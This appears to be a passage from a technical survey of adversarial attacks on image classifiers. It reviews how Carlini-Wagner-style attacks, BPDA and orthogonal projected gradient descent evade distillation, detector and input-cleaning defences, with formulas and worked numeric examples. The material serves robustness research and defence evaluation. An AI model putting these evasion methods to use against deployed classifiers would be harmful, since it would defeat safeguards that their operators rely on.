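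The rate declines at high kappa because the attack on the first network increasingly fails to find an image with the required lead. Such an image may not exist, since pixels cannot go beyond black and white. The comparisons used Carlini's published code, which returns a grey square when it fails, and a grey square rarely gets the chosen label. The rate therefore combines the chance of making a high-confidence example with the chance that it transfers, and a drop in the first is enough to lower it.

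Chen and colleagues credit the shrinkage step in their attack for its better transfer. More thorough optimisation may explain at least as much. They gave the Carlini-Wagner attack 1,000 steps for each value of $c$, a tenth of the usual number, and with the tanh change of variables black pixels need hundreds of steps to start changing. An L1 penalty is evidently not necessary for good transfer, because the L2 attack in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* has none and still transferred nearly 98% of the time for random targets at $\kappa = 50$. That attack makes ten passes, each with its own search over $c$, so it uses far more computation on each image. Above $\kappa = 40$ it beat the Carlini-Wagner attack on both random and hardest targets.

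A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a defence works. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, examples from an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method reached their targets on the distilled network less than 2% of the time on average. Yet the Carlini-Wagner attack, run directly on distilled networks at the same temperature, succeeded on 99.9% of random targets. The examples in the first experiment transferred poorly only because they stopped too close to the boundary of the network they were made on, and the method has no setting like kappa to push them further.

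Even when kappa is high, transfer can fail for reasons other than robustness. The two networks' boundaries may lie in such different directions that moving an image further in the direction that fools one does not help fool the other, even though the defended network has its own adversarial examples close by. A defence that changes the architecture or the training data could produce this mismatch without making the network more robust. The attacker's network may also be a poor copy of the defended one. Successful transfer at a small distortion is therefore enough to show that a defence fails, but failed transfer has to be interpreted alongside the results of a strong direct attack.

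### The 2017 revision

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017), Papernot and McDaniel conceded both that attackers could transfer examples from an undefended substitute and that optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's could evade the defence directly, because it had masked gradients instead of reducing the network's errors. Their revision still trains two networks in sequence but keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits.

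The new soft labels carry a measure of uncertainty instead. After training the first network, the defender runs each training image through it 20 times while dropout randomly switches off some of the neurons. If the ten logits vary a lot between runs, the network is unsure about the image. The second network has an additional output, an outlier class, and the defender divides each training label between that class and the correct digit:

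$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the variance of the logits, summed over the classes, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. An image with half the maximum variance gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for its own digit. The most uncertain image gets 0.9 and 0.1, so the second network learns to reject it. Papernot and McDaniel hoped the network would also reject adversarial examples, as inputs unlike the training data.

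They also added a term to the training loss that resembles the attack's margin loss:

$$-\gamma\,\max\Big(\max_{j \neq l,\,n} z_j(x) - z_l(x),\; \kappa\Big)$$

In this formula $l$ is the correct class, $n$ is the outlier class, $\gamma$ is a small weight and $\kappa$ is 40. As printed, the term does not work. For any image that the network classifies correctly, the difference is negative, so the maximum is 40 and the gradient is zero. The term changes only when a wrong class leads by more than 40, and then it rewards a bigger lead. Papernot and McDaniel probably meant a positive weight and a floor of −40, which would push the correct digit up until it led the other digits by 40.

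On MNIST, the only dataset they tried, accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. The defended network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA adversarial examples with distortions below 4, either by restoring the original label or by assigning them to the outlier class. At distortions above 5, the changes began to alter the digits themselves. The defence also helped against the optimisation attack, which they ran on fewer images because it took more computation, but an "evasion window" remained at $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5.

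An attacker can choose kappa freely, so one such window is enough to defeat the defence. The results outside the window also depend on how the attack treats the outlier class. If the margin loss counts it among the other classes, an image with a positive lead scores higher for the target class than for the outlier class, so the network cannot reject it. A rejection then means that the search failed. If the loss ignores the outlier class, the attack does not target the whole defence. Papernot and McDaniel chose targets only among the ten digits and do not say which classes the margin covered.

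Papernot and McDaniel also ran transfer tests, using substitute networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. The transferred examples fooled the revised network about as often as the direct attacks did, and the network rejected them somewhat more often. The researchers took this as a sign that the new version was less prone to gradient masking, since masking would have made the transferred examples much more successful than the direct ones. The comparison supports that reading but cannot show that either set of attacks was strong. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

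### Distillation in several stages

Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, returned to the original high-temperature recipe and added a third network between the first and the last. They trained each network after the first on the soft labels of the one before, with the same architecture and temperature for all three. They tested temperatures from 1 to 40 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, running Carlini and Wagner's three attacks on all 10,000 test images in each dataset with kappa set to zero.

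The average distortion generally rose with temperature, and fooling the last network usually took a larger change than fooling the earlier ones. Longer chains, with up to six networks after the first, raised the distortion a little further on CIFAR-10. These results are some evidence that distillation really does increase the distance on CIFAR-10, in line with the near-doubling in 2016, but they are harder to reconcile with the flat result on MNIST. Mandal and Guo also counted the images with gradients below $10^{-10}$ and took their rising share as evidence of a smoother network, although inflated logits produce the same pattern.

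Their L0 results are less informative because they capped $c$ at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, well below the $10^{-4}$ at which Carlini and Wagner start that attack. Despite the gains they measured, they acknowledged that against modern attacks "for most cases distillation cannot provide substantial defense."

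## 2017: ten detectors of adversarial examples

Papernot and colleagues had wanted distilled networks to label adversarial examples correctly. Defences with that aim kept failing, and several groups tried instead to recognise adversarial examples and refuse to label them. This looked easier because a detector only has to tell two kinds of image apart, and the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

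Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such proposals from seven papers and evaded all of them. Two of the ten simplify the image before classifying it and reject nothing, but Carlini and Wagner grouped them with the detectors. Most detectors compute a score and reject any image whose score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

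### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested the proposals against up to three attackers, a scheme they took from Biggio and colleagues:

- An unaware attacker runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the bare classifier, not knowing that a detector exists.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector's design and weights, and searches for an image that fools the classifier and the detector together.
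- A partly informed attacker knows the design and the training method but not the weights or the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy and relies on transfer.

Carlini and Wagner tried the partly informed attack only on detectors that had stopped the unaware attacker but failed against the fully informed one. They reasoned that if a fully informed attacker cannot defeat a detector, an attacker with less information cannot either. This is true of the best possible attacks but not always of real ones, because a defence that disrupts gradients can stop a direct attack and still mislabel adversarial images made using another network.

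### Weak attacks and strong attacks

Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers as input. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the examples and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train, so a better version may exist, but theirs caught nearly all the examples from the weaker attacks.

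The table compares detection rates against unaware attackers for five of the proposals, with false-alarm rates in brackets where Carlini and Wagner give them.

| Detector | Weaker attacks | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class in the classifier | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 70% (40%) |
| Gong: separate network | nearly 100% | 98% | 70% (40%) |
| Metzen: network on hidden layers | 99% | not tested | 81% (28%) |
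| Li: statistics of hidden layers | 80% (0%) | 62% (37%) | 56% (40%) |
| Feinman: dropout | 96% (under 1%) | 75% | 95% |

The gap in the row for Li and colleagues is exaggerated, because their own figure of 80% comes from L-BFGS examples on ImageNet. Their design chains several such tests and rejects an image if it fails any of them. With the thresholds needed to detect the stronger attack, the full chain rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

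Several detectors worked on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of them. Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, and Gong and colleagues train a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones. When Carlini and Wagner trained both on examples from their own attack, the detectors caught about 98% of new ones. Of the 1.5% that the Grosse network missed, it classified half correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeded. Both detectors recognised targeted examples even after training only on untargeted ones. Neither group had claimed that its method worked on CIFAR-10.

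*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar gap between the datasets. Its detector compares a network's output before and after simplifying the image. It caught 99.3% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST with 1.7% false alarms, and 95.3% on CIFAR-10 with 20.3% false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of the clean images.

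Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares whole sets of images, which should be easier than judging images one at a time. The test detected no significant difference between clean images and Carlini-Wagner examples, even with 100 images on MNIST or all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10.

### An extra class for "detected"

The Grosse network already has a class for adversarial examples, so a fully informed attacker can run the Carlini-Wagner attack on it unchanged. The margin loss then asks the target to beat the adversarial class along with all the others. For detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner built the same situation artificially. Let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. They added one more entry to the classifier's $N$ logits, which makes a classifier with $N+1$ classes:

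$$G(x) = \Big(Z(x)_1,\ \dots,\ Z(x)_N,\ \big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_j Z(x)_j\Big)$$

If $Z_D$ is positive, the last entry is larger than every ordinary logit and $G$ outputs "detected". If $Z_D$ is negative, the last entry is smaller than the highest logit and $G$ outputs the classifier's own label. The attack uses $G$ in place of the logits.

Suppose the attack on the cat photograph, with dog as the target, has moved the logits for cat, dog and ship to 1.4, 1.6 and −1. The network already classifies the image as dog, but the detector's logit is 0.5, so the fourth entry of $G$ is $1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.4$. The margin loss is $2.4 - 1.6 = 0.8$, and the search continues. If it lowers the detector's logit to −0.25 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the fourth entry falls to 1.2. The highest rival is now cat at 1.4, so the margin is −0.2 and the attack has succeeded against both the classifier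 and the detector.

A single trade-off constant $c$ suits a whole search only if the loss changes at a fairly steady rate, so the formula uses the detector's logit instead of its probability. The same reasoning led Carlini and Wagner to the margin loss in 2016. They describe $G$ as "mostly linear". Its last entry is a product of two logits, so its slope varies, but typically by a small factor.

The construction also works only if the highest ordinary logit is positive, which they do not mention. With logits of −1, −2 and −4 and a detector logit of 0.5, the last entry would be −1.5, and $G$ would classify a rejected image as accepted. Adding the same constant to every ordinary logit fixes this without changing the classifier's predictions.

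All three neural detectors failed completely against the fully informed attacker. On MNIST, every attack on the Grosse network and the Gong detector succeeded, and the average distortion rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 2.26 and 2.31 respectively. On CIFAR-10, these two raised the average by less than 5%, while the Metzen detector raised it from 0.169 to 0.227, or 34%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a distortion of 0.227 changes each by about one grey level.

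Withholding the weights from the attacker helped little. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and defender each half of the MNIST training data. Examples made on the attacker's Grosse network fooled the defender's 98% of the time at an average distortion of 5.3. The same procedure had the same success rate on unprotected networks, at a distortion of 5.1. For the Metzen detector, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred. A higher kappa raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%.

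### Blank borders and blurred images

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much a set of images varies along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied it to the images' pixels and noticed that adversarial examples have unusual values along the lowest-ranked directions. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where it was enough to catch an attacker who didn't know about the detector, and then looked for the cause.

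The digits in MNIST sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. The attack slightly brightens some border pixels, which does not happen in natural digits. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an informed attacker can evade the detector by leaving the low-ranked components unchanged.

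Bhagoji and colleagues proposed training the classifier on only the top-ranked principal components of the image, so that an attacker would have to change those components. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks this way, keeping between 9 and 784 components. Fooling the network with 25 components took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one with all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and an ordinary convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool than almost any of them. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to the input of a convolutional network, it gave no protection.

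Li and colleagues' second proposal, which they called "overly simplistic", replaces every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before classifying the image. Against an attacker unaware of the blur, it undid 80% of low-confidence examples, which is plausible because those images lie right at the decision boundary and almost any disturbance can push them back. Images made without knowledge of the blur needed about three times the distortion to still fool the classifier after blurring. Averaging is one more convolutional layer, and an attack can differentiate through it like any other. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the blur included, the average distortion was no higher than without the defence.

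### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues compared images by the values in the network's last hidden layer, which reflect the content of an image better than its pixels do. Let $h(x)$ be those values, let $t$ be the label the network gives to $x$, and let $X_t$ be the training images with that label. The detector computes

$$KDE(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

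and rejects the image if the result is too low. (Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign, without which the score would rise with distance.) An image that the network calls a dog should resemble other dogs in this layer, and the hope was that adversarial examples would not.

On MNIST this worked against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored higher than the originals they came from. Because they usually looked more typical of the wrong class than the clean images did of the right one, no threshold on the score could make the detector work.

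To beat the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the attack:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log KDE(x') - \epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

Carlini and Wagner set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log KDE$ over the training images, so the penalty is zero only when the adversarial image looks more typical than half of them. The logarithm keeps the penalty from flattening out when the density is tiny. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then changes it until it passes the detector. Splitting the attack into two stages allows a different constant $c$ in each.

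The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, and Carlini and Wagner concede that people begin to notice changes of that size. The detector therefore had some effect on MNIST. Keeping the training data secret did not make it more effective, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the data succeeded with the same distortion.

### Dropout

Feinman and colleagues' other detector relies on randomness. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, normally only during training. Here the defender leaves it on, classifies the same image $L$ times and measures how much the probabilities vary:

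$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

If every run gives the same probabilities, $U$ is zero. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. This is strict enough that the detector rejects an image if one run confidently gives a different class from the other 29. For example, if 29 runs assign probability 1 to dog and one assigns probability 1 to cat, the averages are 29/30 and 1/30, and $U$ is 0.064.

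This was the only detector in the study that caught more of the unaware Carlini-Wagner attack's examples on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%). For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner first reused the function $G$, replacing the detector's logit with $U(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the results, and the defence would have looked moderately strong if they had stopped there.

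They traced the failure to $U$, which depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of $c$ works throughout the search. The probability-based losses of 2016 had the same flaw.

The working attack does not use $U$ at all. It draws $K$ fixed networks, each with a different random set of neurons switched off, and adds up the margin loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

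With kappa at zero, the sum reaches its minimum only when every sampled network gives the target label. If $K$ is large enough, networks that the attacker has not sampled will probably agree too, which lowers the measured uncertainty. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average distortion was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the level without the detector. Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest distortion any defence required, though they report 3.81 for kernel density.

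An image that fools many random versions of a network must be nearly as robust as one that transfers to a different network. Carlini and Wagner estimated that transfer on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion, which explains most of the increase. Because the images are this robust, a partly informed attacker does nearly as well as a fully informed one. Images made on one MNIST network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, raised the rate to 98%. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, even though the changed CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals.

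### What kappa does to detectors

Many researchers still evaluated their later detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples with kappa at zero, which sit at the decision boundary. In 2018, for instance, Ma and colleagues proposed studying adversarial examples through local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around an image quadruples the number of neighbours, the dimension is two, and if it multiplies the number by eight, the dimension is three. They measured LID in each layer of a network and found higher values for adversarial examples than for clean images.

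Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied kappa in the attack and trained a new detector for each value on examples made with that same value, which favours the defender. The detection rates were:

| Kappa | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 89% |
| 10 | 54% | 65% |
| 20 | 37% | 43% |
| 30 | 31% | 43% |
| 40 | 49% | 40% |

Training one detector on all five values at once did not help. It caught no more than 45% of examples at any kappa on either dataset. Its detection rate was half the earlier rate on the easiest CIFAR-10 examples and barely higher on the others.

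Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, evaded a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack. They made high-confidence adversarial examples without using the detector, keeping the largest change to any pixel small. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the adversarial images as clean, compared with 98% of the clean images.

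Ma and colleagues had tried an informed attack of their own, adding a penalty on LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and reported that it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the search had got stuck, since an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually. The penalty's gradient depends on the distances to the current nearest neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient does not lead towards a low score. Here an attacker who ignored the detector did better than one who followed its gradient. (Ma and colleagues had not offered LID as a defence.)

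Other detectors share LID's weakness. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) mixed Carlini-Wagner examples of different confidence and found that three earlier detectors performed poorly on them: LID, a combination of Feinman's two methods, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This last detector measures how far an image's hidden values lie from those typical of each class. They suggest that the supposed signs of adversarial examples may exist only near the decision boundary. Their own method masks one pixel at a time and measures how unevenly the pixels contribute to the predicted class. It had the same problem until they added measurements from the hidden layers.

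Sometimes a higher kappa appears to help the defender. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) combines a kernel density test with a minimum confidence. A fully informed Carlini-Wagner attack with kappa at zero passed the density test but failed the confidence test. At a kappa of 5, none of its examples passed the density test, and the paper concludes that fooling both tests at once is difficult. The result was the same for an ordinary network as for one trained with the paper's special loss, so it is at least as likely that the attack's search got stuck as that the defence is strong.

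### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of it. The resulting classifier correctly labels every image within $\epsilon/2$ of that clean image.

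Suppose the detector is robust at distance 2, and an attacker moves a clean image by at most 1. If the detector accepts the altered image, the detector's label is correct. If it rejects the altered image, the classifier searches within distance 1 of it for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean image is that close and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $1 + 1 = 2$ from the clean image, so the detector labels it correctly, and the classifier copies the label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

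The reverse also holds. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, which rejects any image that has another image within $\epsilon/2$ that the classifier labels differently. With unlimited computing time, the option to reject therefore doubles the distance at which robustness can be achieved.

That condition is the weak point of the argument, because searching for an accepted image is a hard optimisation problem and nobody could run such a classifier in practice. A strong detector would therefore be consistent with what researchers know about practical classifiers. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. He also points to defences with mathematical guarantees. The best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10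 at a given distance, and the best such detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. Feinman and colleagues' results implied at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distortion of 1.35, where the best classifier reached 36%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's implied 76% on ImageNet, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken several of the detectors. Researchers could have used the theorem to identify suspect claims without building an attack.

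### Newer attacks and newer detectors

Carlini and Wagner asked designers to attack their own detectors with full knowledge, to test on more than MNIST, and to report how many adversarial examples a detector catches at a 1% false alarm rate. Such attacks proved difficult to do well. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues explain why adding a detector penalty to the classifier loss, as in the attack on kernel density, often fails. The search can use all the allowed distortion to make the detector very confident that the image is clean, while the classifier still gives the right label. Avoiding this requires a well-chosen weight between the two losses, and the best weight may change during the search.

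Their attack follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the target label, then follows the detector's. From each step, it removes the part that would affect the other network. Suppose the gradient of the classifier loss is $(1, 0)$ and that of the detector score is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A plain descent step for the classifier would raise the detector score by 0.8 per unit. Removing the overlap leaves $(0.36, 0.48)$. Descending along this direction still reduces the classifier loss, though more slowly, and leaves the detector score unchanged to first order. This fixed-budget attack reduced the accuracy of four published defences to zero, while their detectors did worse than guessing. For one of these defences, the reported success rate of attacks had been only 2%.

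Detectors are still commonly tested on Carlini-Wagner examples made without knowledge of the detector. *AdvScan* (2026), which looks for signs of an attack in a chip's power consumption, considers Carlini-Wagner as one of three attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025), which relies on features of the image itself, uses it as one of four.

Such tests can still mislead. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct a classifier's hidden layers from its last one. Adversarial examples tend to produce large errors at a few layers. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini-Wagner example scored higher than a clean image 99.99% of the time. But when Yun and colleagues attacked their full detector directly with a fixed-budget method, it withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of images at a 5% false alarm rate.

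Pairing the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised that to 93%. This figure covers only images the classifier labels correctly initially, and does not subtract false alarms. If the classifier were right on 85% of clean images, the system's accuracy by Tramèr's definition would be at least 74%. That is below the 79% the best classifiers had reached at half the distance by 2021, so his theorem gives no reason to doubt the 93% figure.

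The detector in *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) compares an image's hidden values with a typical example of each class in two ways. One comparison is sensitive to many small differences and the other to a few large ones, and the detector rejects the image if they favour different classes. Li and Shoukry prove that if the classes are far enough apart, no sufficiently small change can make both comparisons favour the same wrong class. But the proof covers only small changes to the hidden values, and a tiny change to the pixels can change those values a lot. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97% of adversarial examples and 96% of its alarms were correct, compared with only 71% of its alarms on a harder dataset with 200 classes.

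Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier, and reject an image if the second network gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. They set the threshold for about 5% false alarms. They then took adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier and counted how many also got past the detector:

| Informed attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
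|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L-infinity | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Four older kinds of detector let through 97% to 100% of adversarial examples under the first attack, so the new one is an improvement, but only against the type of change it trained on. The odd result for STL-10 may come from the limits on distortion. The L-infinity attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which on a 32 by 32 colour image allows an L2 distortion of at most 1.74, while the Carlini-Wagner attack could go up to 3.0. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same L-infinity limit allows an L2 distortion of up to 5.2, and there the Carlini-Wagner attack had the tighter limit.

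## Defences that clean or scramble the input, 2017 to 2026

Some defences try to repair every image before classifying it, whereas detectors reject suspicious ones. Others add randomness so that an attacker cannot predict exactly which network will process the image. If the repair step is an ordinary neural network, an attacker can treat it as the classifier's first few layers and run the Carlini-Wagner attack on the whole system.

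### Defences that fell to the unmodified attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke two defences in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. One of them, by Zantedeschi and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and limits the output of each neuron. It replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, with a bounded version that also reduces everything above 1 to 1. Zantedeschi and colleagues promised only that a successful attack would have to make visible changes to the image.

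The other defence, APE-GAN, puts a cleaning network $G$ in front of the classifier. Its designers trained $G$ to turn fast gradient sign examples back into normal-looking images. The attack only has to replace $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$ in the margin loss.

The attack succeeded every time. For random targets, the average distortions were:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
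| Bounded activations only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise and bounded activations | 2.58 | 0.67 |
| Undefended (APE-GAN test) | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| APE-GAN | 2.17 | 0.72 |

The noise defence raised the distortion the attack needed by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and adding bounded activations to it made almost no difference. APE-GAN raised the distortion by 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. Even the largest CIFAR-10 distortion, 0.72, would change each pixel value by only about three grey levels if spread evenly.

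Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN's "cleaned" images were, on average, about a third further from the originals than the adversarial images were. Cleaning darkened faint lines that the attack had added. The attack had found changes that $G$ amplified, which is unsurprising because $G$ had trained only on examples from a much cruder method.

### MagNet and its hidden autoencoders

The defence in *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) relies partly on secrecy. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce clean images well and others badly. MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction differs too much from it, and otherwise passes the reconstruction to the classifier. Rejection is meant to catch large adversarial changes, while reconstruction removes small ones. MagNet needs no adversarial examples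 for training.

MagNet's claimed protection depended on what the attacker knew. If the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence's weights, and made the adversarial images using the undefended classifier, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled 99.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The figure stayed above 99% on MNIST for kappa up to 40, and above 80% on CIFAR-10 for kappa up to 100. The CIFAR-10 figure dipped at intermediate values of kappa, where the changes were too large for the reconstruction to remove but too small for the detector to flag.

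"MagNet: a Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples" (2017) claimed no protection against a white-box attacker. An attack run through the autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero, and the paper argued that such attacks were very hard to prevent. It proposed defending instead against a "graybox" attacker, who knows the design and training data but not the weights. This defence borrowed the idea of a secret key from cryptography. It used eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under graybox attack was then about 81%.

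That number follows almost entirely from the attacker's odds of guessing which autoencoder the defence would use. The attacker made each image to fool one autoencoder. It always fooled that one, but the other seven led to the correct label about 92% of the time, and seven eighths of 92% is 81%. The test also used a kappa of zero and left out the detectors, because the standard attack could not handle them. Meng and Chen recognised that an attacker might try to fool all the autoencoders at once, but they did not test such an attack.

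Carlini and Wagner did. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\ 0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is a local copy of the reconstruction step, $\ell$ is the margin loss with a kappa of 1, $D_j$ is a local detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The attack searches for the constants $c$ and $d$ at the same time. To leave a safety margin, the local detectors rejected 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the real ones.

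The defender's system classified the resulting images as the attacker's target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner got these results without tuning any settings. As with the dropout detector, an image that fools enough sampled versions of a defence usually fools a version the attacker has never tried. Hiding the weights therefore gave very little protection, because the attacker could train close substitutes.

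An attacker may not need to know that MagNet is in use. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial images against the undefended classifier, using the Carlini-Wagner attack with an added L1 penalty. About 90% of these images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 10% and 52% without the penalty.

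The comparison has weaknesses. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original results, so their copy was probably easier to fool. They also gave each attack only 1,000 steps per value of $c$, which handicaps the tanh version on black pixels. Their distortion figures do not show whether the L1 attack simply made bigger changes, because several of the reported L1 distances are smaller than the L2 distances, which is impossible if both use the same scale.

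### When the gradient stops helping

All these attacks could compute a useful gradient through the whole defence, but many later defences prevented this. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and describe three causes.

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Rounding, for example, usually gives the same value after a tiny change to a pixel, so its derivative is zero. Numerical errors can have the same effect, as they did in distilled networks. Other defences are random, and a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Some defences run a long loop, such as hundreds of steps that search for a cleaner version of the image. Differentiating through the loop multiplies one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to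 nearly 14,000, so the gradient can vanish or explode.

### A stand-in on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for steps without a useful derivative. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the network's output, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Cleaning steps return something close to the image they receive, so the simplest approximation is a function that returns its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1.

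Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 and then computes the score $4u - 2$, where $u$ is the rounded value and a negative score means the wrong label. A pixel of 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.4. The true derivative is zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the pixel. With the stand-in, which treats the rounding step as having derivative 1, the derivative of the score is 4, and the attack darkens the pixel in steps of 0.05. The first two steps take it to 0.57 and 0.52, which both still round to 0.6. The third takes it to 0.47, which rounds to 0.4, so the score drops to −0.4 and the label changes.

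The gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass should still use the real defence, because otherwise the attack optimises against a different system. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was much less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

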